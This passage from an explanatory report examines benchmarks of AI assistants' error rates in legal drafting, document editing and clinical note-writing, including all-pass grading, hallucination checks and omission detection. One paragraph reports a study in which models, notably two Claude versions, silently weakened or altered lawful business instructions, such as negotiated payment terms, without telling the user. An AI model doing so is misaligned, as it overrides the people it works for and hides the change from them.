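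Zhu's calculations discard the models' actual failure rates at the start. They put every benchmark on a common scale by subtracting its average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models' scores vary. If every model failed half as often on one benchmark, its standardised scores and all the correlations would stay the same. Standardising is a sensible way to study how benchmarks relate, but it can't produce a failure rate.

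To convert a general score into a failure rate, a firm would first have to test a range of models directly on its own contracts. It could then fit a line relating the models' general scores to those results and use it to predict how a new model would do. Zhu's method likewise relied on other models' scores on the benchmark it was predicting.

The prediction would still be uncertain. When Zhu used the simple average to predict performance on the professional benchmarks, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If models' success rates on a firm's contracts had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a similar error would be almost five points. A model with a predicted failure rate of 6% could easily fail on 1% of contracts or on 11%. That may be accurate enough for choosing which assistants to try, but not for deciding how closely a lawyer must check the drafts.

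## Direct tests of drafting legal and business documents

A law firm can learn most about how often an assistant produces bad drafts from tests in which models write whole documents. Several such tests have appeared since 2025. On one of the most demanding, the leading model gets about 96% of the details right but fully completes only about a quarter of its assignments. Whether that is a good result depends largely on how drafts are graded.

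### Three ways to grade a draft

Suppose a firm asks an AI assistant to draft a supply contract and lists twenty things the contract must contain. The draft gets nineteen right but leaves out the cap on liability.

The firm could ask a lawyer to compare this draft with one by another lawyer and pick the better one, without knowing which is which. Repeating this over many drafts gives a win rate. A blind comparison takes in qualities that nobody thought to list, such as clarity, but the result depends on how good the other lawyer's draft is. The draft without a cap could win if the lawyer was careless, and an excellent lawyer's draft could beat a sound one.

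Counting the requirements met avoids that problem. The draft meets 95% of them, and the average of such scores over many tasks is the criterion pass rate. This helps the firm see which requirements the assistant tends to miss, but it weights the liability cap and the page numbers equally.

Under the strictest method, a draft passes only if it meets every requirement, and the all-pass rate is the share of drafts that pass. The draft without a cap fails, as would a draft that met none of the twenty requirements. Of the three results, the all-pass rate is the closest to a success rate for whole documents, provided the list includes all the requirements that matter and no others.

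### Comparison with experts' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind comparison on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and an expert's finished document to compare with the model's.

The published results cover 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Experts in the same occupation ranked unlabeled documents, taking more than an hour on average for each comparison. They judged documents from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the human expert's 47.6% of the time. Claude did especially well on layout and formatting and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the top-ranked model isn't necessarily the one with the fewest errors. The graders could also sometimes guess which documents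 came from a model, since Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Two human graders agreed on a comparison 71% of the time. OpenAI trained a model to grade the comparisons, and its grades matched those of the human graders 66% of the time.

A document that loses to an expert's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing documents. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic, a category that covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new grader thought GPT-5's document was better.

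GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If the sample was typical, no more than about 18% of its documents lost and were unfit for use, including less than 2% that were catastrophic. The researchers didn't check the winning documents this way, and some of those may also have contained serious mistakes.

They also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying the model first and redoing the work if its document wasn't good enough:

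expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

Here w is the model's win rate. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a document. With GPT-5, the expected time is about 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have been slower than without any model. The formula is pessimistic because it discards usable documents that don't beat the expert's, but optimistic because it leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

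GDPval tasks are also more fully specified than a partner's instructions. The request contains the full context, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges that a lawyer might have to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right document.

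These win rates are for models from 2025. Newer models have Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2.1, which Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* lists alongside the company's legal test. The ratings come from blind comparisons, and a firm can use them to rank current models but not to find out what share of their documents would be good enough.

### Thirty contract tasks, with lawyers for comparison

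*Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*, a September 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, comes closer to the law firm's question. The group collected 30 drafting tasks from practising lawyers and gave them to 13 AI tools and to in-house lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. It used expert review and automatic scoring against set criteria to judge whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate.

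According to LawSites, a legal technology news site, the human lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time. The tools averaged about the same, but ranged from 44% to 73.3%. The best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3%, and the best lawyer scored 70%. On 30 tasks, that is a difference of one draft, 22 compared with 21.

The lawyers and the tools tended to make different mistakes. One task called for a 10% penalty, and a lawyer wrote 9% while every tool got it right. Another required details from a template, a term sheet, some emails and a screenshot, and only the human draft had the complete company information. On high-risk tasks, tools built for lawyers warned about legal risks in 83% of their drafts, compared with 55% for general tools and none for the lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* reported that general tools were nevertheless ahead in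 reliability by less than a point.

The human baseline is the most useful part of the study because it shows how strict the grading was. A firm that read only that a tool was unreliable on more than a quarter of contracts might reject it, even though experienced lawyers failed the same test more often. However, the tasks were of junior to mid-level difficulty, and the lawyers spent an average of just under 13 minutes on each, so they might have done much better with an afternoon.

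### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, the legal AI company, released a much larger test in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 grading criteria. Each task is a piece of work that a partner would give an associate, based on a real matter handled by practising lawyers. The instructions average only fifty words, and the model has to find what it needs in a folder of documents.

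In one task, a fictional client wants to buy Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control clauses, which give the other party certain rights if Crestview gets a new owner. The model has to find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. It receives a folder with eight important contracts and other documents that may be irrelevant, such as an annual report.

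The rubric for this task has 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine legal issues. A simple criterion checks whether the memo reports that a particular licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. Harder ones check whether the memo adds up the total financial exposure or reconciles contracts that define a change of control differently. AI models grade the memo against these criteria.

A memo passes only if it meets all 57 criteria. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because either of the two it missed could change the price or surface after the deal closes.

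Harvey kept a separate set of tasks private for scoring. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026) reported the first scores, which were low. Claude Opus 4.7 led with an all-pass rate of 7.1%, and two other Claude models managed 5.4% and 4.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% of the tasks, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 0.8%. Opus 4.7 cost about $51 and took about 22 minutes per task. When Harvey divided the areas of law into three groups, a different model came first in each.

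Grupen and colleagues also found that runs in which a model checked its draft and then revised it had an all-pass rate 1.5 points higher on average, while runs with no check after drafting had a rate 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model's rate was only 7.1%. They don't prove that checking caused the improvement, since better models may check more often.

### From 96% of the criteria to 27% of the tasks

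Two testing companies now run Harvey's 120 private tasks. The newer leaderboard, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dates from November 19, 2026, and uses Harvey's tools and grading method with some technical fixes. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade every document separately, and the final score is the average of their all-pass rates.

Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%, although it meets 96.3% of the criteria. The gap is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a task has n criteria and the model meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of meeting them all is

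P(all pass) = pⁿ

The public tasks average 60 criteria each. With p = 0.963, the chance of meeting all 60 is 0.963⁶⁰, or about 10%. Harvey later described tasks of this kind as averaging 50 criteria, which would raise the chance to about 15%. Gemini's actual score is well above both figures, so its failures seem to be spread unevenly across the tasks.

One explanation is that failures cluster, as when a model overlooks one contract and misses every criterion that depends on it. Another is that rubrics vary in length. The largest have hundreds of criteria, so some must be much shorter than average, and short ones are far easier to pass. If half the tasks had 20 criteria and half had 100, the average would still be 60, but a model that met each criterion with 96.3% probability would pass about 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or 25% overall.

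| Model | Criteria met | Expected all-pass rate, 60 criteria in every task | Expected all-pass rate, half with 20 and half with 100 | Actual all-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10% | 25% | 27.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 96.1% | 9% | 23% | 23.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 6% | 20% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.8% | 4% | 17% | 17.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 4% | 17% | 16.3% |

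The lengths of 20 and 100 are invented, but they reproduce the real scores quite closely without any clustering. There is probably some clustering as well, since a model's errors on one document are unlikely to be completely unrelated, but these totals don't show how much. This matters to a firm because errors that come from one overlooked contract are easier to find and fix than the same number scattered through a memo.

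The failed tasks were mostly near misses. If Gemini missed 3.7% of criteria on average across all tasks, and none in the 27.1% of tasks it passed, it missed about 5% in those it failed, or three items on a 60-item rubric.

When a model already meets most criteria, small changes in its criterion pass rate also have large effects on how many tasks it completes. Gemini 4 Argon's criterion pass rate is only 1.7 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it completes two-thirds more tasks. If each task had 60 independent criteria, a model would have to meet about 99.8% of the criteria to complete 90% of the tasks.

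With only 120 tasks, the leader's score has a standard error of about four points, so the top five models, which scored between 23.3% and 27.1%, are too close to rank with confidence. They differ more in price. Muse Ember cost $0.12 per task and Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55.

Errors in the test itself also matter more under all-pass grading, because a single impossible criterion makes its whole task impossible to pass. For the November version, Harvey replaced one mismatched source document and removed 17 criteria that no model could have met, which could have made up to 17 of the 120 tasks impossible. These corrections are one reason not to read the rise from 7.1% in May to 27.1% in November as pure progress. It is fairer to compare two models on the same version of the board, where GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 7.1% and its November successor scored 16.3%.

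### Why the rankings disagree

A firm that chose its assistant by general scores might well choose Claude Fable 5.2, even though it scored lower than GPT-6.2 Astra on a legal test. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Fable 5.2 first on its general index and GPT-6.2 Astra second. On Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey's legal test, Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.0%. On the Vals AI board, Fable 5.2 scored 5.0% and came 37th of 44 models.

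A lack of legal knowledge is unlikely to explain the newer Claude Fable's poor result on the test of long legal assignments. LegalBench tests legal reasoning with short questions, and Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* listed two earlier versions, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, in the top two places in October, with about 88.5% each. Gemini 4 Argon was third with 88.3%, yet Gemini went on to lead the test of long assignments. Finding every relevant indemnity in a folder and writing it up evidently takes different abilities from answering a question about indemnities.

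The two legal boards' results also differ from each other, mainly because Artificial Analysis checks for hallucinations, which are statements that the source documents don't support. In Harvey's studies, hallucinations had been a major reason lawyers preferred one document over another. Under the check, introduced with version 1.1, a document that meets every criterion still scores zero if it contains a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point.

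| Model | Vals AI score | Artificial Analysis score | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

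The three OpenAI models rarely hallucinated, and their scores on the two boards were within two points of each other. Meta's two Muse models, Qwen and Grok hallucinated much more often and scored only about half as much on the board that penalised it. The effect is clearest in Muse Spark 1.3, another Meta model, which met 96.0% of the criteria on Artificial Analysis' board, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and scored 8.9%.

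Fable 5.2 doesn't fit the pattern, so other differences between the leaderboards must matter too. Artificial Analysis uses three newer judges: GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. When the company launched its version in July, it also ran the models in its own agent program, without Harvey's tools for producing Word documents, and required exact file names. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 14.2%, followed by two models at 7.5%. Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable, so Fable 5.2's 7.2% doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse at legal work.

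A firm that checks drafts against the source documents might reasonably care more about missing items than about hallucinations, which its lawyers could catch. A firm that relies on the assistant's account of a large data room should give more weight to the hallucination figures. Both should also check the reasoning setting. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at its highest effort, which cost $6.35 per task, and 8.1% at medium effort, which cost $2.49.

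### What Astra for Law adds

OpenAI's product for lawyers, Astra for Law 6.2, has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, at 20.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 15.0% at the same effort. On 120 tasks, these scores are equivalent to 25 and 18 complete documents.

A newly trained model probably isn't the reason, since OpenAI still called the product a "model configuration" in November. According to Artificial Analysis' board, the product has a built-in legal search index, which the ordinary model lacks.

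The index may not explain the whole gain. Harvey designed each task so that the folder contains the documents needed to complete it. A search index can supply a statute or precedent that the memo should cite, but it can't help the model notice a clause in the client's own contract. OpenAI's legal instructions could have helped with that by making the model more thorough. Artificial Analysis tested only the full product, so separating the two effects would take one run with only the instructions and another with only the index.

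The gain could also be partly luck. Astra for Law met 94.4% of the criteria and the ordinary model 93.8%, a much smaller gap than the 5.8 points between their all-pass scores. If the two had been tested on separate sets of 120 tasks, the standard error of that 5.8-point gap would be about 4.9 points. They were tested on the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but a lead of seven documents is still fairly weak evidence. Vals AI's leaderboard doesn't include Astra for Law, and the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth there.

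Training on legal assignments can also raise scores. Harvey built its model Tenet by training the open model Kimi K3 with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 tasks structured like those in its benchmark. The reward increased with the share of criteria met and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for meeting every criterion. The all-pass rate on the private tasks rose by 9 points, nearly doubling.

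Some of that gain may have come from the software around the model. Harvey gave Tenet an extra tool for signalling that it had finished, and compared Tenet's score with one Vals AI had measured for the original Kimi K3. On a different legal test, moving Kimi K3 into Harvey's software raised its score from 58.8% to 67.5%.

The contract results should interest a law firm more because they are closest to its own work. Harvey has a separate set of 500 tasks in contract drafting, review and negotiation, and keeps 50 more for scoring. Tenet passed 20% more of these 50 than Kimi K3 did, a gain of 2 percentage points. This implies all-pass rates of roughly 12% for Tenet and 10% for Kimi K3, a difference equivalent to one task in 50. Harvey reports that Tenet had the best score of any model it tested, so the leading model met the rubric's standard on about one task in eight.

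### Whether all-pass grading is too strict

All-pass grading counts a good memo with one missing date as a failure, just like a memo that a lawyer would have to rewrite. A partner would add the date and send the memo out. Harvey's criteria include formatting choices as well as legal conclusions, so some failures on its benchmark may take a minute to fix.

Human lawyers would probably fail many of the tasks too. A lawyer who got each point right 98% of the time, independently, would meet all 60 criteria in only about 30% of documents. Neither legal leaderboard includes a score for lawyers, so we can't tell from them whether 27% is better or worse than an associate would do. Other tests suggest that lawyers might not do much better. They were reliable on only 56.7% of the 2025 contract tasks. In a study of legal research by Vals AI (2025), AI products beat a group of lawyers on 75% of questions,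 by an average of 31 points, though the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question.

Artificial Analysis has responded to the objection with a near-pass rate, which counts documents that miss no more than one or two criteria and contain no material hallucination. Allowing two misses could make a model that otherwise looks nearly useless look fairly dependable. For example, a model with a 96.3% chance of meeting each of 60 independent criteria would meet them all about 10% of the time, miss at most one about 34% of the time, and miss at most two about 62% of the time.

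Forgiving any two omissions isn't safe either, because one of them could be the liability cap. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, grade contract clauses by their worst defect instead. They score a clause x from 1 (ready to use) to 5 (severely defective) on nine aspects, such as legal soundness, completeness and the allocation of risk, and take the highest score as the result:

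R(x) = max s(x, d)

where s(x, d) is the severity of the clause's defects on aspect d. A clause with one fatal flaw can't make up for it with good grammar, but a clause whose only flaw is trivial still gets a good grade.

One study tested four small, cheap models on 22 kinds of clause, with prompts aimed at 34 kinds of failure. Of almost 9,000 clauses, 23.9% were ready to use and 16.8% were generally safe. Another 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were seriously problematic or possibly unenforceable. Only seven clauses were in the worst category. A typical serious defect was a cap on liability with no exceptions for fraud or breach of confidentiality. The strongest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, produced seriously defective clauses 12.8% of the time.

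Those rates would probably be lower in a firm's own work, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke failures and left out the most capable models. A panel of language models scored the clauses, and people reviewed about a tenth of them. But the method gives a firm information that an all-pass rate leaves out, because the firm can set the level of defect it will accept and count only the clauses that exceed it.

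All-pass grading was too lenient about invented facts. Before Artificial Analysis added its hallucination check, a memo could contain one and still meet every criterion, as long as no criterion covered it. A firm that writes its own checklist faces the same problem, because it can list the clauses a contract must contain but not every false statement an assistant might add.

### Lawyers who use AI

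Most firms would use an assistant with a lawyer reviewing its work, so they need to know how good the final document is. The best test would be a trial that randomly assigns some lawyers to use the assistant and has graders mark the finished documents without knowing who used it. In the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, which used random assignment with members of the public, people using the models did far worse than the models did alone.

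The contract study is weaker evidence. Artificial Lawyer reports that lawyers who used the AI tools produced reliable drafts 61.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for lawyers alone and 57% for the tools alone. With 30 tasks, a gain of about five points could easily be due to chance. The 61.5% rate is also well below what the best tool achieved alone, so if the figures are right, the lawyers either used weaker tools or lost some of the benefit of the good ones. In the study's survey of 72 lawyers who use AI, 35% said easier checking would do most to increase their use of it, and 21% said better accuracy would.

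In an early and widely reported example of failed checking, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, noted that many similar cases had followed. It also noted that general chatbots in its own earlier study had hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal questions. Those chatbots used old models without legal search.

The problem persists with newer assistants. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a brief in a Delaware federal court that cited authorities that AI had invented. The magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and imposed sanctions of $3,000 on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. A firm that relies on a second lawyer to catch mistakes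 should therefore make sure that lawyer will have enough time.

A firm can't use court sanctions to work out how often an assistant invents a citation. Courts deal only with the invented citations that somebody notices, and the number of sanctions cases would rise if lawyers used AI more, even if the models became more accurate. Artificial Analysis' hallucination figures are better for comparing models because every model does the same 120 tasks. However, the check compares each document with the client's files, so a lawyer would still have to look up every case the assistant cites.

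## Direct tests of editing documents and writing clinical notes

A lawyer who looks up every case an assistant cites will catch an invented one, but with some errors there is nothing to look up. If a lawyer asks an assistant to renumber a contract and it also changes the notice period from 60 days to 30, the contract still looks finished. A clinical note that leaves out an allergy looks the same as a note about a patient who has none. Tests of document editing and clinical note-writing show how often such errors happen and how easily a checking procedure can miss them.

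### Making an edit and undoing it

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to a document when a model edits it many times. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments has a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten editing tasks, and related files that the model doesn't need.

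Grading an edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, which an expert would have to write. The researchers avoided this by using edits that a second instruction can reverse. In the accounting example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Each edit and its inverse form a round trip of two interactions. The researchers ran ten round trips in a row, each starting from the document the previous one produced.

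A separate program for each domain compares the result with the original. The recipe program gives 40% of the score to the ingredients, 40% to the steps and 20% to the tips. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score a lot, but rewriting 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect it. A 25% loss therefore means losing a quarter of the score, not necessarily a quarter of the words. General measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, agreed only moderately with these programs.

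After 20 interactions, the best three of the 19 models had lost an average of 25% of the documents' content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73.1% and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%. The average loss across all 19 was about 50%. The main exception was Python code, where 17 models lost almost nothing. The researchers considered a model ready for a domain if it kept at least 98%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in only 11 of the 52 domains.

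The researchers gave four OpenAI models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With these tools, the models lost about 6 points more on average, and GPT-5.4 lost 3 points more. A program can change one line without retyping the rest, but the models still rewrote many files by hand. The tools also gave them two to five times as much text to read.

### From two interactions to twenty

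If a model kept the same share r of a document's score on every round trip, it would keep

rⁿ

after n round trips. The table compares this prediction with the actual results after ten.

| Model | Kept after 2 interactions | Predicted after 20 | Kept after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
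| Mistral Large 3 | 82.4% | 14% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 6% | 35.8% |

Small losses add up, but more slowly than the formula predicts. This may be because the most fragile parts of a document are lost first, and because some edits were repeated, as most environments had fewer than ten.

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, but by the end Kimi had kept a third more than GPT-5. In each later round trip, GPT-5 lost about 7% of what remained and Kimi lost less than 4%. A firm that tried one edit with each model would have had no reason to prefer Kimi. Extrapolating from that trial wouldn't have corrected the problem, because the formula underestimates GPT-5's final score by about 7 points and Kimi's by 25.

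Short tests are also misleading because models seldom lose content a little at a time. Laban and colleagues counted a drop of 10 points or more in one round trip as a critical failure, and these failures caused at least 80% of each model's total loss. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, and by the tenth in 55.2%. Most short trials of GPT-5.4 would therefore look nearly perfect. Almost half of its ten-round-trip runs had no critical failure, so someone who compared the document with the previous version after each edit would usually find little wrong, but would occasionally prevent a great deal of damage.

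The stronger models' errors may be harder to spot. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors into it. For example, a reviewer could notice a missing schedule from the page count, but not a changed payment date.

Losses were greater in longer documents. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files raised its score on the main test from 71.5% to 77.8%. A lawyer who gives the assistant a forty-page precedent and attaches the rest of the client's folder would be working in conditions closer to the harder ones in these tests, with long documents and irrelevant files.

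### How far the editing results apply to products

The paper attracted enough attention that Microsoft, where its authors work, published a clarification by May 2026, titled *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long chains of edits with little human checking between steps. The benchmark measures how well content survives, not whether users complete their tasks or are satisfied. The note gives losses of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, the range of the paper's five best, and less than 1% for Python.

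Microsoft also points out that the researchers used a simple set of tools, while commercial products can add checking steps and software designed for a particular kind of document. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as a product's failure rate, but Microsoft's note includes no measurements of how much those additions help. The test was easier than office work in some ways, because its documents were short and its instructions fully specified each task.

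The models have changed too. GPT-4o kept 14.7% of the score, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, kept 71.5%. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and its successors, so current models may well do better.

Later editing tests found a similar weakness in longer jobs. In *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of 210 tasks, agents did substantially worse when they had to track more steps and preserve a document's structure. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on Microsoft Word files in November, and even the strongest scored lower when it had to combine several edits. *WordEval* used artificial documents and warns against treating its scores as expected accuracy on real ones.

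*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026), a December study, gave 15 current models 145 lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. It counted how often each model weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%, although Fable had led Artificial Analysis' general index the month before. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%, with GPT-6.2 Sol at 12.4%.

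The difference was largest on legal prompts, where the two Claude models made silent changes 70.8% of the time and the others 19.9%. The legal figures are rough because the prompts covered 12 business areas, with about a dozen prompts each. Even 19.9% would be a serious problem for a law firm, because a softened clause can read well and still not be what the client agreed to. When AlShikh challenged 65 of Claude's changes, about three-quarters of its replies included an admission that it had substituted its own judgement, but a lawyer would have to notice a change before challenging it.

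### Notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to review and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The researchers wrote 40 of the consultations and took the rest from public collections, including one in which UK doctors saw actors playing patients.

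A language model searched every note for errors in twelve ways. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third model settled disagreements. This process confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some of the errors were invented names or dates that a hospital's patient record would normally have supplied. Without those, the rate was 24.8%.

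One scribe halved a paracetamol dose in one note. In another, it recorded an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer to the allergy question was inaudible. This could lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. The true rate may therefore be higher than 31.3%, or clinicians may tend to accept whatever a reviewer has flagged.

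The error rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. When the researchers changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of candidates that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. If a hospital compares two vendors' published error rates, the difference may therefore reflect how strict each vendor's reviewer was.

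### Comparisons with notes by people

Human-written notes also contain errors, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt an AI scribe needs error rates for both. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own 2025 study in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, led a larger comparison in 2026. Eleven AI scribes and 18 people wrote notes on five simulated primary care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The AI notes scored lower than the human notes on all ten aspects of quality. UW Medicine (2026) reports that they did especially poorly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary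 care* (2026). EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes* adds that the difference was not statistically significant in two of the five cases, both of which involved accented speech.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a small outpatient trial, found the opposite. It compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same appointment, and the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 while the clinicians' notes averaged 34.6. The AI notes scored higher on thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower on accuracy. The results may differ because these clinicians were writing ordinary notes during a working day, whereas the people in the Veterans study knew that the study was about their notes. The evidence from emergency departments is also mixed. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison across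 710 visits in which AI and human scribes scored about equally for adults, but the AI did worse for children.

These scores come from versions of the PDQI-9 rating scale, which may not be consistent enough to support a firm conclusion. In an older study that Fox and colleagues cite, two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency notes had a correlation of only 0.07. A hospital also can't tell from a quality score how many notes contain a dangerous error, because a well-organised note with the wrong dose may still score highly.

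### Clinicians' notes as an answer key

Many tests of AI scribes score a note by comparing it with one that a clinician wrote. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe this reliance on clinicians' notes as the first obstacle to measuring omissions. They checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the visits, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in the UK collection and 7.1 in the American one. More than half of the UK discrepancies were missing facts.

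Scoring against such a key may penalize a scribe for correctly recording a fact the clinician left out, but not for omitting it. Clinicians often leave out details on purpose to keep a note short, and the researchers' standard was stricter than ordinary documentation requires, so the counts do not measure bad medicine.

The researchers therefore built their own answer key from the transcripts. One model listed the facts from each consultation, and three other models checked the list. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, then removed one known fact and changed nothing else.

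Removing a fact was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a clinical note. An examination finding, for example, might be mentioned again in the diagnosis. The researchers made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact. A panel of models accepted only 71 and rejected the others, mostly because some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally.

The main test used 293 notes with a missing fact, 202 with something added or altered, and 112 repaired notes with nothing wrong. The fact was completely gone from 150 of the 293 notes, and the others still contained a fragment or a second mention of it.

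### Whether a model judge notices the gap

The researchers tried eight versions of a model judge, each of which read the transcript and the note. Some checked only whether the note's contents were true, and others also checked whether it left out anything important. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score. Each version judged a note either once or eight times.

In one comparison, the researchers measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below the same note without the flaw, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The eight judges reached 79% to 94% when the flaw was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Detecting flaws would be even harder for a hospital, because it has only one version of each note. The two judges that flagged the most omissions, at 40% and 42%, also flagged 32% of the notes without flaws.

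The researchers think the judges miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to check. A judge can find an invented aspirin allergy in the note and look for it in the transcript, but if the note doesn't mention allergies, nothing in it leads the judge to search the transcript for them. Rewording the instructions, taking eight votes and having a program rewrite the prompt all failed to produce a usable detector.

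The same weakness could affect document editing. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which models received both an original document and an edited version. The models were good at finding inserted text, but their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find deletions. An assistant that reviews its own edit may therefore overlook a clause it has dropped, even when it has the original to compare.

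### Checking one fact at a time

Detection improved when the researchers gave the judge something definite to look for. One method first lists the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and rates how serious it would be to omit each one. It then checks whether the note contains each fact. The other method puts similar instructions into a single prompt and lets the model reason at greater length. It costs about five cents a note, a tenth as much as the first method when there is one note per visit.

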